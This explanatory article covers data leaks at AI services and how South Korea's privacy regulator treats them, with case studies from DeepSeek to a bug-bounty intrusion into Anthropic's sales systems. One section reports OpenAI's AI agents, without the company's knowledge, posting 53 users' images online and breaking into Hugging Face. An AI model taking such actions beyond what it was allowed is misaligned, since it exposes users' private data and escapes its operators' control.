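# Data leaks at AI services and how regulators respond: the case of South Korea

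## What AI services hold about people, and who oversees it

An AI service is a product through which people send requests to an AI model. Usually it is a chatbot or an API (a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their own software). The best-known chatbots are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies keep personal information to run these chatbots. This is information that identifies a living person, either alone or when easily combined with other information, and European law calls it "personal data". A data leak occurs when the organisation responsible for personal information loses control of it, or when people with no right to the information can access it.

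Many countries have a privacy regulator, a public body that enforces the law on personal information, investigates leaks and can penalise the organisations responsible. South Korea's is the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). It ruled on a leak at OpenAI in 2023, and on 10 November 2026 it began investigating Anthropic over a leak of Claude business accounts.

### Four kinds of record

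What a leak exposes depends on which records got out, and an AI company has four kinds.

AI services hold mostly the same account and billing records as any online shop. Under its *Korea privacy policy*, OpenAI collects a user's name, contact details, login credentials, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, along with the IP address, device and rough location for each visit. Anthropic's privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 also lets it require a government ID and a selfie from some users, and the resulting record can include a template of the person's facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Korean law sets stricter rules for biometric data used for identification, which it classes as "sensitive information", and for passport and driving-licence numbers, which it classes as "unique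 identification information", according to the Korean chapter of Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, written by the Seoul law firm Kim & Chang.

Conversations and uploaded files are harder to describe, because users decide what goes into them. This data includes prompts, answers, documents, photos, voice recordings and whatever the service fetches from a connected mailbox or drive. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also lists shared screens, browser pages and, on phones, call and message logs. Much of this data is about other people. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a reply to a landlord's email gives it the landlord's words, and ChatGPT users who connect their phone's address book upload the details of contacts who may never have used the service.

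OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes the data its models learn from as public material from the internet, data from partners, and information that its researchers provide or generate. This training data can also include consumer conversations, depending on the user's settings. Public web pages name many people who have no account with any AI company, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists a separate "Non-User Privacy Policy" for them. Removing one person's sentences from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a customer table.

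The fourth kind of data has little to do with AI. The companies recruit staff and sell to businesses, so they hold job applications and lists of sales contacts. Anthropic has a separate privacy notice for job applicants, and OpenAI receives information from marketing vendors about potential customers of its business products. A leak of sales records can expose names and work email addresses without exposing any conversations.

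### One message, from typing to deletion

Suppose a woman in Seoul with a free Claude account pastes in blood test results and asks what they mean. Anthropic encrypts the message in transit and in storage. Its servers are in the United States or other countries, according to its July 2026 policy as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot open the conversation, but they can if she submits it as feedback or if they need to review it to enforce the company's usage policy.

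The conversation stays in her history until she deletes it. Anthropic then removes it from her history immediately and from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If her account allows training, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If she later withdraws that permission, Anthropic will leave her old and new chats out of future training, but it does not remove them from training runs already under way or models already trained.

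A "de-identified" chat may still contain identifying details. According to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic separates a chat from the user's ID and email address before anyone reviews it, and limits access to a small number of people who work on training. But if a user shares a blood test with her name printed at the top, her privacy depends on the tools Anthropic uses to filter or obscure sensitive details in the text itself. On the same page, the company advises users to think before sharing health records.

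Anthropic's help pages describe training on chats as something the user allows, while its policy permits it unless the user opts out. Both descriptions fit the 2025 change, when Anthropic (2025) showed existing users a pop-up and required a choice from anyone who wanted to keep using Claude after 8 October. The setting does not cover some uses. If an automated system flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the chat for two years and the system's score for seven, and may use the chat to improve its detection of harmful content even if the user has opted out. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, Anthropic may store the entire conversation for five years.

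ChatGPT follows much the same timetable, but according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately to the account's library. OpenAI also lists legal duties among the exceptions to its 30-day rule, and in 2025 a court order in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against the company required it to keep chats that users had deleted.

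Google relies more on human readers. Reviewers, some of them contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors see them and keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. If a user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google stops using their future chats this way, unless they send feedback. Google still keeps each chat for 72 hours, and people may read it for safety reasons.

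### Business accounts

Companies, schools and public bodies buy access on other terms. The defaults compare as follows.

| | Consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats: until deletion, or for a period the Enterprise customer sets. API requests: up to 30 days |
| Claude: training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only with the customer's express permission |
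| ChatGPT: storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers set the period |
| ChatGPT: training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Not by default |
| Gemini: storage | 18 months, adjustable by the user | The organisation's administrator controls the setting |
| Gemini: training | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Separate terms for work and school accounts |

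With business accounts, the employer or school is the customer and manages the data controls, so an employee who types a message may have less say over it than a private user would. OpenAI lets administrators of a business account see its members' content. If someone signs up privately with a work email address, the company may tell the employer that the account exists.

For customers who want no storage, Anthropic offers "zero data retention", under which it stores neither prompts nor answers once it has returned the answer (*API and data retention*). Since 9 June 2026, however, it has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, even for these customers, and only organisations with a special arrangement can avoid this. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks show up only across many requests, for example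 when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. It says that its staff can read this material only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. Even with these controls, up to a month of text that was previously not stored could now leak.

A business contract does not always mean shorter storage than a private account. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines, in tools such as its coding agent Claude Code, for six years by default, unless the organisation has set its own limit or the sessions are under zero data retention.

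Eligible OpenAI customers can also choose to have their content stored in South Korea. The option to keep the model's computation within a region is available only for the United States and Europe, so a Korean company's data may be stored in Korea but still sent abroad each time an employee asks a question.

### Controllers and processors

Privacy law assigns responsibility by role. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and distinguishes controllers from processors. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller needs a lawful basis for each use, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and answers to the people whose data it uses. The processor has narrower duties. It must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure, and tell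 the controller about any leak.

South Korea's general privacy law is the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), in force since 2011. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf called it Asia's toughest data privacy law soon after it took effect, and still held that view in *Korea's PIPA* (2026). The law centres on organisations that process personal information in order to run files of it as part of their work. Such an organisation is roughly what European law calls a controller, but the Korean word means something like "one who handles", and some English versions translate it as "handler" or even "processor", which in European usage is the opposite role. Here "controller" means the organisation in charge. The Korean counterpart of the processor is the "entrustee".

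Korean law distinguishes delegation from provision to a third party by whose purpose and benefit the work serves. If a company passes customer records to a supplier that works on them for the company's benefit, that is delegation, according to Chambers, and the company needs a written contract and must disclose the arrangement, but it does not need the customers' consent. If the recipient uses the records for its own purposes, the company has provided them to a third party and needs consent or another legal ground.

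An AI company can be a controller for some data and a processor for other data at the same time. OpenAI's American company is the controller for private ChatGPT users in South Korea, while the customer's contract governs content that OpenAI processes for businesses. Anthropic calls itself the processor for requests sent to Claude through its own API, but Amazon is the processor when customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. Within a single business account, the January 2026 version of Anthropic's privacy policy described Anthropic as the controller when it gave the customer and its staff access to the product, and as a processor when it handled data on the customer's behalf. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a regulator can reach a different conclusion.

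### The PIPC and its powers

The PIPC enforces PIPA. It can demand documents and inspect premises, and it opens cases after leak reports, after press coverage, or during regular inspections, which it outlines in a work plan at the start of each year. It must give written notice before investigating and again before imposing a sanction, which must be proportionate. According to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*, the PIPC can order a company to stop an infringement, temporarily suspend its processing of personal information, or take other protective steps. In milder cases it can issue an improvement recommendation, a formal request that a company change its practice. A company planning an AI product whose legality is unclear can work out a compliant design with the PIPC before launch.

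The Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), the PIPC's technical partner, also receives leak reports and often carries out investigations for the PIPC, but it has no enforcement powers. The science ministry investigates the security side of an incident, often at the same time, so a hacked company may face several sets of investigators.

### Administrative fines and penalty surcharges

The PIPC can impose two kinds of monetary penalty, which differ greatly in size. An administrative fine (*gwataeryo*) is for breaching a procedural duty, such as reporting a leak on time, and the law caps it at a fixed sum. For example, the maximum for refusing to cooperate with an investigation has been 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, according to Shin & Kim (2026), another Korean law firm. A penalty surcharge (*gwajinggeum*) is for graver violations, such as using personal information without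 a lawful basis or leaking it through poor security, and its ceiling rises with the company's revenue. Chambers calls the surcharge an "administrative penalty", which is easy to confuse with the fine.

The PIPC often imposes both a surcharge and a fine in one case. In August 2025 it ordered a telecommunications carrier that had leaked the personal information of more than 23 million users to pay a surcharge of about 134.7 billion won and a fine of 9.6 million won. The surcharge was about 14,000 times the fine, so readers of a headline that the PIPC has "fined" a company learn very little about the size of the penalty unless they know which of the two it was.

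The ordinary maximum surcharge is 3 per cent of total revenue. Until 2023, only revenue related to the violation counted. Now all revenue counts except what the company can prove is unrelated, and according to Chambers, this shift in the burden of proof has pushed surcharges up. After a leak, a company is exempt from the surcharge if it proves that it had taken every security measure PIPA requires (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). If a company has no sales, or calculating them is impracticable, the maximum is two billion won, according to the English text of the law published by Prighter.

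Two changes in 2026 raised the maximum fines. Since 11 September, the ceiling has been 10 per cent of revenue for repeated violations within three years and leaks affecting ten million people or more, if they involved intent or gross negligence, and for leaks that result from a failure to obey an earlier corrective order. The other change, in force since 19 May, matters a good deal to fast-growing companies. The PIPC used to base fines on average revenue over three years, and now uses that average or the previous year's revenue, whichever is higher. For example, an AI company with revenue of 100 billion, 300 billion and then 800 billion won in successive years has an average of 400 billion. Its 3 per cent ceiling would have been 12 billion won under the old rule and is 24 billion under the new one. In a 10 per cent case, the ceiling is 80 billion. All these figures are before the company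 subtracts any revenue it can show to be unrelated to the violation.

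## What counts as a leak

### The Korean definition

Article 34 of PIPA sets out a controller's duties after the loss, theft or leakage of personal information. The PIPC defines these words in its Standard Guidelines, its general rules for applying the Act. *의료기관 개인정보 유출사고 대응방안* (2024), a set of slides from May on leaks at hospitals, gives the wording in force since 4 January 2024. Under this wording, a leak occurs when personal information leaves the controller's management and control and a third party can learn its contents, unless this happened under the law or by the controller's own free will.

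To count as a leak, the information must identify someone. The theft of a trained model's files would not be a leak unless personal information came out with them. The information must also leave the controller's control, which extends to suppliers working on its instructions. A third party must be able to learn the contents, but the wording does not require proof that anyone read them. The release must not be the controller's own choice. A company that hands over records under a court order, or decides to give them to a business partner, has not leaked them, although it may have broken other rules.

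The PIPC's English page, *Reporting on Divulgence of Personal Information*, still has the older wording, under which a leak occurred when the controller lost control of the information or allowed an unauthorised person to access it. The older Korean text also listed situations that counted, such as a lost or stolen laptop, an outsider's access to a database, or a file that reached the wrong person. That list covered a lost laptop with an encrypted disk. Under the current wording, there is a good argument that this is not a leak, because whoever finds the laptop cannot read the disk.

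It is less clear whether information has leaked when anyone could have reached it but perhaps nobody did. South Korea's Supreme Court considered this question in 2014, under an earlier law on online services, in a case about a mobile carrier whose customers' details could be reached by outsiders through a website. The court defined a leak in almost the same words as the current guidelines. It held that if nobody had viewed or accessed the details, the carrier still controlled them, so weak security alone did not amount to a leak.

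Korean officials have a separate word, *nochul* or "exposure", for personal information left visible on a website. A government guide on preventing it, *홈페이지 개인정보 노출방지 안내서* (2020), dates from 2008 and is in its seventh revision. After the 2014 judgment, a company with an exposed database could hope to show from its access logs that nobody had accessed it. Such evidence has mattered less since 11 September 2026. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue* (2026) reports that controllers must now also tell people about a suspected leak.

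### The European definition

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a "personal data breach" as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. European regulators therefore speak of breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Only a breach of confidentiality counts as a leak in South Korea. If an engineer at an AI company accidentally deletes the only copy of a million users' chats, it is not a leak there because nobody else can read the chats, though it is a breach in Europe because the users have lost their data.

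In another respect the European definition is narrower, since it requires a breach of security. If a company's managers decide to sell customer data to an advertiser without a lawful basis, they break the GDPR, but the sale is not a data breach because the company's security has not failed. South Korea does not count the sale as a leak either, because the controller chose to make it.

A leak does not prove that the company did something wrong. In a December 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that unauthorised access to data does not by itself show that security was inadequate. The agency still had to prove that its measures were appropriate. South Korea similarly exempts well-secured companies from its surcharge.

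### Databases left open

The chatbot of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became popular around the world in January 2025. That month, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs (records of software activity), including users' chats, secret keys that give programs access to DeepSeek's services, and details of its internal systems. Anyone could run commands on the database through a web page, so an attacker could have changed the data as well as read it. Depending on the settings, an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server.

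Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. The oldest entries dated from 6 January and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so these logs were open to the internet for about three weeks at most. Nobody has published the number of people affected, and the million log lines are a poor guide because one chat can produce many lines. CPO Magazine reported no clear sign of abuse, but noted that ordinary scanning was enough to find the database, so others could have found it before Wiz.

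This was a leak under both laws, to the extent that the logs identified people. In Europe, a missing password that lets strangers read personal data is a breach of security leading to unauthorised access. In South Korea, the 2014 judgment would not have helped DeepSeek, because Wiz was a third party and had read enough of the logs to describe their contents. The researchers' good intentions make harm less likely but do not change this. It is less clear how many people the logs identified. A question about a recipe identifies nobody on its own, but it becomes personal information if the same log has an account number that DeepSeek can easily match to a user.

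Two much larger exposures came to light early in 2026, and both began with basic mistakes. The technology site 404 Media reported that a security researcher had gained access to the stored conversations of Chat & Ask AI, a phone app for using models from OpenAI, Google and other companies. Its developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps, so almost anyone could register as an approved user and read the conversations. The researcher said he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. Codeway fixed the problem within hours of hearing from him.

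The second case involved fewer conversations, but the users were children. In January 2026 *Wired* reported that two researchers had used an ordinary Gmail account to sign in to a web console belonging to Bondu, a maker of talking stuffed toys. They could see children's names and birth dates and more than 50,000 transcripts of conversations with the toys. Bondu took the console offline within minutes. It said it had found no evidence of access by anyone except the researchers, but the case still meets the definition, for the same reason as DeepSeek's. Bondu's logs are also easier to classify than DeepSeek's, because many had a child's name attached.

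The Chat & Ask AI conversations leaked from the app developer's own storage. The security of the companies that made the models had no bearing on the leak, even though people who use such an app may think they are talking to ChatGPT or Gemini.

### A breach at a supplier

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used the website where developers manage their API access. In November 2025 hackers got into Mixpanel's systems after sending a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the contents of the customer records they exported as names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, the websites people had come from, and user or organisation ID numbers. The records contained no chats, passwords,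 payment details or API keys.

OpenAI first said the incident affected API users. On 19 December it added that the incident also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer site. It said it had told all of these people at the time of its original notice, but it gave no total.

As OpenAI stressed, the breach was not in its own systems. That may affect who was at fault, but it does not decide whether OpenAI's users suffered a leak. Mixpanel collected the records for OpenAI's purposes, so it appears to be a processor, or an entrustee in Korean terms. OpenAI was still responsible for the records, and once the hackers had copied them, OpenAI no longer controlled them and a third party could read them. The position is similar under the GDPR, because Article 4 covers data wherever someone stores or processes it for the controller.

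When a supplier is breached, the controller may not learn straight away whose data was taken. Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November, according to OpenAI, or 8 November, according to SiliconANGLE. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not hand over the affected records until 25 November. Until then, OpenAI could not check for itself whose details were in the stolen file. It published its notice the next day. Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller of a breach without undue delay (GDPR-Text).

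The stolen fields are useful to criminals, even if they seem less sensitive than a chat history. A fraudster who knows the name and email address on a person's OpenAI developer account can write a convincing message asking for a password. OpenAI warned users about such messages and stopped using Mixpanel.

### Images that AI agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. CNA reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) that the agents had done this without the company's knowledge. According to 문 (2026), in *오픈AI 에이전트, '챗GPT' 개인 이용자 이미지 무단 유출 논란*, OpenAI found the posts while investigating its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

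The images came from accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Before training, OpenAI removes the account details from such data and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). As a result, the company said, it could not link the images back to their owners. This also means that it cannot easily warn them.

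Anyone who had one of the unlisted links could open the image, as 서울신문's *챗GPT에 올린 ‘내 사진’이 인터넷에…53장 외부로 샜다* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI has said only that the agents posted the images before it added safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in. It strengthened its test environment in August, so some of the images had probably been online for weeks by the time of the announcement. The hosting sites have removed most of them. OpenAI's figure is 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) found it unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users with several images each.

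A ChatGPT bug had shown some users other people's details in March 2023, so the newspaper was also wrong to call this the first known security incident at OpenAI to affect user data. This leak does seem unusual, because no outsider broke in and no employee decided to post anything.

Whether the incident was legally a leak depends on what the images show. OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether they showed real people. PIPA expressly includes images among the things that can identify someone, and in Europe a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data even without a name. OpenAI's filter, as the company describes it, looks for names and numbers, but a face can identify someone without either. If even one of the 53 images is a selfie, or a photograph of a letter that the filter failed to clean, the incident would seem to meet both definitions. If they are all drawings of imaginary creatures,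 no personal information has leaked, regardless of how the agents behaved.

A company would have a weak argument if it claimed that a posting by its own agent was the company's act and so not against its will. OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data", and nobody there had chosen to publish the images. The GDPR's definition explicitly covers accidental disclosure. The Korean wording refers to the controller's free will, and a company does not exercise its will when its software does something the company never intended.

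### Conversations that users shared

ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, both have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page and gives the user a link. In the summer of 2025 journalists found large numbers of these pages through ordinary Google searches.

*Fast Company* reported in July 2025 that Google listed about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health, relationships and work. A researcher later collected nearly 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, according to 404 Media. Users had to tick a box marked "Make this chat discoverable" before search engines could list the page, and smaller text explained what this meant. OpenAI withdrew the option on 31 July, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and worked with search engines to remove the pages. In August *Forbes* reported that Google had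 listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Grok's users had pressed the share button, but xAI had not warned them that search engines could find the shared conversations.

Most of these pages probably do not count as leaks, even though they were open to everyone, some for months, and contained more intimate material than the Mixpanel file. The company had built a feature to publish conversations that users selected. Nobody got past its security, so the European definition is difficult to apply. The South Korean definition excludes disclosures made of the controller's "free will", and designing a service to make these pages public is close to that.

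Suppose a man shares a Grok chat about his depression with his sister without understanding the setting, and a colleague then finds it on Google. The definitions depend on the controller's control and security, and his misunderstanding changes neither. He may find this answer unsatisfying, since he never meant to tell his colleagues, but he can complain about the design of the service and the information he received about it.

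Article 25 of the GDPR requires default settings that do not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned takes some action. ChatGPT users at least took an action aimed at search engines by ticking a box. Grok users only pressed a button that many people would take to mean sending a link to a friend, so xAI's position looks weaker. In South Korea, Article 23 of PIPA applies where a service makes information public and this may reveal sensitive information, such as a person's health. If the controller judges that there is a risk to privacy, it must explain beforehand, in an easily understood form, that the information may become public and how to keep it private.

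The answer could change if a company had told users that only people with the link could see a chat, and an engineer then forgot to include the instruction that tells search engines not to list it. Strangers would be able to read the chat, which neither the company nor the user intended, and the case for calling it a leak would be strong in both places. Much therefore depends on what the company said the button did, and a regulator would want to see the exact wording on the screen at the time.

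A shared chat may also contain information about someone who had no part in the decision to share it. A woman who asks a chatbot how to deal with her brother's drinking can agree to make her own words public but cannot consent for her brother. European law may apply to her even though she is a private individual. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled that a Swedish church volunteer who put details about her colleagues on a web page was not engaged in a purely personal activity, because anyone on the internet could read the page.

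### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, and its users often treat them as friends, partners or therapists. Its parent company, whose assets include the users' conversations, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and on 4 November the court approved rules for auctioning those assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

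Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a press release by California's attorney general, which gives the states' figures: more than 21 million US accounts are affected, and over 2.1 million of them belong to minors. The data on offer includes account information, chat histories, IP addresses and the risk scores the company gave to users it flagged. Each chat is linked to a user's profile.

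The first bidder for the app and its data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. The judge made Character.AI disclose that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the company (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Smirks and Pangs opened at $10 million and won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and certain legal claims. Character.AI announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether the sales can go ahead (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

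The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia object to the sale of Character.AI's data, citing a privacy policy that told users the company did not sell personal information. Defenders of the sale can point to the company's terms, which make an exception for transfers when the business is sold, as *챗봇에 털어놓은 속마음이 경매판에?* (유, 2026) describes. The states fear that the buyer would not have to follow the old policy and could resell the conversations without telling anyone. An earlier group of 39 states and the District had asked for nine conditions on the data, but *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 48-page draft contract for bidders contained none of them.

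In an American bankruptcy, if the privacy policy in force when a company files forbids it to pass on personal information, the court can approve a sale that departs from the policy only if a privacy ombudsman has been appointed and nobody shows that the sale would break other laws. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the promise "we do not sell" covered the whole company or only its everyday business.

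Whatever the court decides, the sale is not a leak. Character.AI is choosing to transfer the records, under a judge's supervision, to a publicly named buyer. The Korean definition excludes transfers a controller makes of its own free will, and the European definition requires a breach of security, which the sale would not involve. The conversations could still leak during the sale, for example if the company let bidders read chats they had no right to see, or if an employee copied the files before leaving.

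Under South Korean law, a company that transfers its business can pass on users' personal data without new consent, but it must tell users in advance and explain how they can refuse. 유 points out that the law has no separate check for bankruptcies. If a chatbot service failed, a Korean user who missed the notice could therefore find that the buyer owned years of their private conversations, even though no leak had taken place.

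### Leaks and unlawful collection

The argument over Character.AI also concerns how the company got the data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have had no legal right to collect or use the information at the core of its assets, and that the court should halt the sale until it determines whether the company had that right. Jones opens with a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". If people shared their secrets because of a false promise, transferring the data securely to a responsible buyer would not fix the problem.

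A leak is the escape of personal information from a company's control. It differs from unlawful collection, which is a fault in how the company obtains or uses the information, and either can happen without the other. A retailer suffers a leak if hackers steal customer addresses that it collected with proper consent. A company that copies people's private messages without a lawful basis has collected them unlawfully, even if it keeps them secure.

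Korean institutions distinguish leaks from other privacy violations in practice. The PIPC website has one page for reporting leaks and another for reporting infringements of privacy rights. One Korean university's response plan, *개인정보 침해사고 대응방안*, classifies sharing information with a third party without consent or legal grounds separately from sending it to the wrong person by mistake. The distinction also matters to the people affected, because a leak calls for warning them urgently and stopping the information from spreading, while the usual remedy for unlawful collection is for the company to stop using the information and delete it.

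Chatbot operators may have to delete data about people who never used the chatbot. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, gave the example of a user mentioning an acquaintance's sexual orientation. People mentioned this way will probably not receive a notice if someone steals or buys the conversations.

An AI model can complicate the distinction between unlawful collection and disclosure, because it may reproduce passages from its training data when a stranger asks the right question. If a company trained the model on personal information without a lawful basis, the collection was unlawful, and reproducing that information may also be a disclosure.

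### The incidents compared

The last column gives the response of the company or of public authorities.

| Incident | Data | Cause | Scale | Leak in law? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Chat text, secret keys, internal logs | Database with no password | Over 1 million log lines; number of people unknown | Yes, where logs identify people | DeepSeek closed the database. Italian and Korean regulators acted against the app over other privacy issues, including transfers abroad in the Korean case |
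| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats, summer 2025 | Conversations, some about health | Share buttons created pages that search engines could list | Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT chats; over 370,000 Grok chats | Probably not | OpenAI withdrew the search option |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, emails, locations, account IDs | Hackers tricked their way into a supplier | OpenAI gave no number | Yes | OpenAI notified users and dropped Mixpanel |
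| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | Conversations | Misconfigured storage | About 300 million messages, over 25 million people | Yes | Codeway fixed the fault within hours |
| Bondu toys, January 2026 | Children's names, birth dates and conversations | Console open to any Gmail account | Over 50,000 transcripts | Yes | Bondu took the console offline |
| ChatGPT images, disclosed September 2026 | Images that users had uploaded | AI agents posted them to outside sites | 53 images | Yes, if any image identifies someone | Hosting sites removed most images at OpenAI's request |
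| Character.AI sale, late 2026 | Conversations, account data, risk scores | Bankruptcy auction | Over 21 million US accounts | No | 42 attorneys general objected in court |

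## The leak of Claude business accounts and Korea's investigation

On 8 October 2026, Cathedral, an American security startup, entered some of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems through a weakness in software that Anthropic had bought from another company. The systems held contact and account details of Claude's business customers, including some in South Korea. About a month later, the PIPC opened a formal investigation. Most of what is publicly known comes from Anthropic and Cathedral, which disagree about how Cathedral behaved.

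### Cathedral and its motives

Cathedral was only a few months old at the time. Its founders, Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein, had all been engineers at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the now disbanded US cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, according to Cyber Daily's *Ex-DOGE engineers launch new AI firm to bolster US military cyber* (2026). They planned to build AI tools for offensive and defensive US military cyber operations. By July, investors had put in $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to the OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026). This AI-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor listed no harm from the company's work at that point.

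*The Washington Post* first reported the intrusion on 26 October, after reading a draft of Cathedral's write-up. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the Post's article in detail. People familiar with the matter told the Post that Cathedral had wanted to draw attention to the security problems of America's leading AI developers. As the Pentagon's chief data officer, Kliger had taken part in an official exercise on what would follow if a foreign power obtained a leading AI lab's research.

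Cathedral also sells security tools, and a break-in at one of the best-known AI companies is good advertising for them. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work. Anthropic had its own reasons to play the matter down, since it had just filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Anadolu Ajansı's *Birkaç aylık şirketin, Anthropic'in iç verilerine 12 saatten kısa sürede sızdığı bildirildi* mentions both the filing and the intrusion.

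### The intrusion

Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Companies run these programmes so that outside researchers will look for weaknesses and report them, usually for a reward, instead of selling or using them.

Cathedral says its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. Anthropic told the Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to a commercial product only after failing (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts can be true if Cathedral's figure excludes those days.

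Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that "we shut off their access the same day". That day seems to have been 10 October, since Anthropic later told its customers that it learned of the intrusion then. Cathedral had entered on the 8th, so it may have had access for up to two days. Anthropic disabled the commercial software and switched it back on after the supplier confirmed a fix. It also informed US federal officials. Cathedral told the supplier about the weakness but has not named the supplier publicly, for security reasons.

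Other companies use the same software for administration and sales. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone except Cathedral exploited the weakness. This is somewhat reassuring, but the monitoring behind the statement caught only "some" of what Cathedral did, and Anthropic can hardly speak for the supplier's other customers.

OpenAI could stress after the Mixpanel breach that nobody had entered its own systems, but Anthropic could not, because Cathedral had used a supplier's product to get inside. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft write-up at the Post's invitation and concluded that Cathedral had found a serious problem. He thought that every company struggles with the risk from outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic had managed its software suppliers less well than it could have. An employee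 who resigned publicly in September had already criticised Anthropic for relying on ordinary commercial software while it handled dangerous technology.

An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration reacted more strongly, telling the Post that the write-up had circulated inside the government and raised national security concerns. The official argued that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. The administration is in dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and is also working with Cathedral on exercises about AI threats. Stamos's judgement is therefore the better guide to how serious the weakness was.

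### What the systems held

The Post's article was mainly about Anthropic's internal affairs. Cathedral had accessed meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and conversations about advanced AI models on the workplace messaging service Slack. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, and said these contained some business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records.

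The Korean case concerns those last items. 서 and 최 (2026), in *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출*, an exclusive for the Korean news site iNews24, listed what had leaked from accounts on Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to large organisations:

- names and email addresses
- account IDs and organisation IDs
- the customer's plan
- measures of usage and spending

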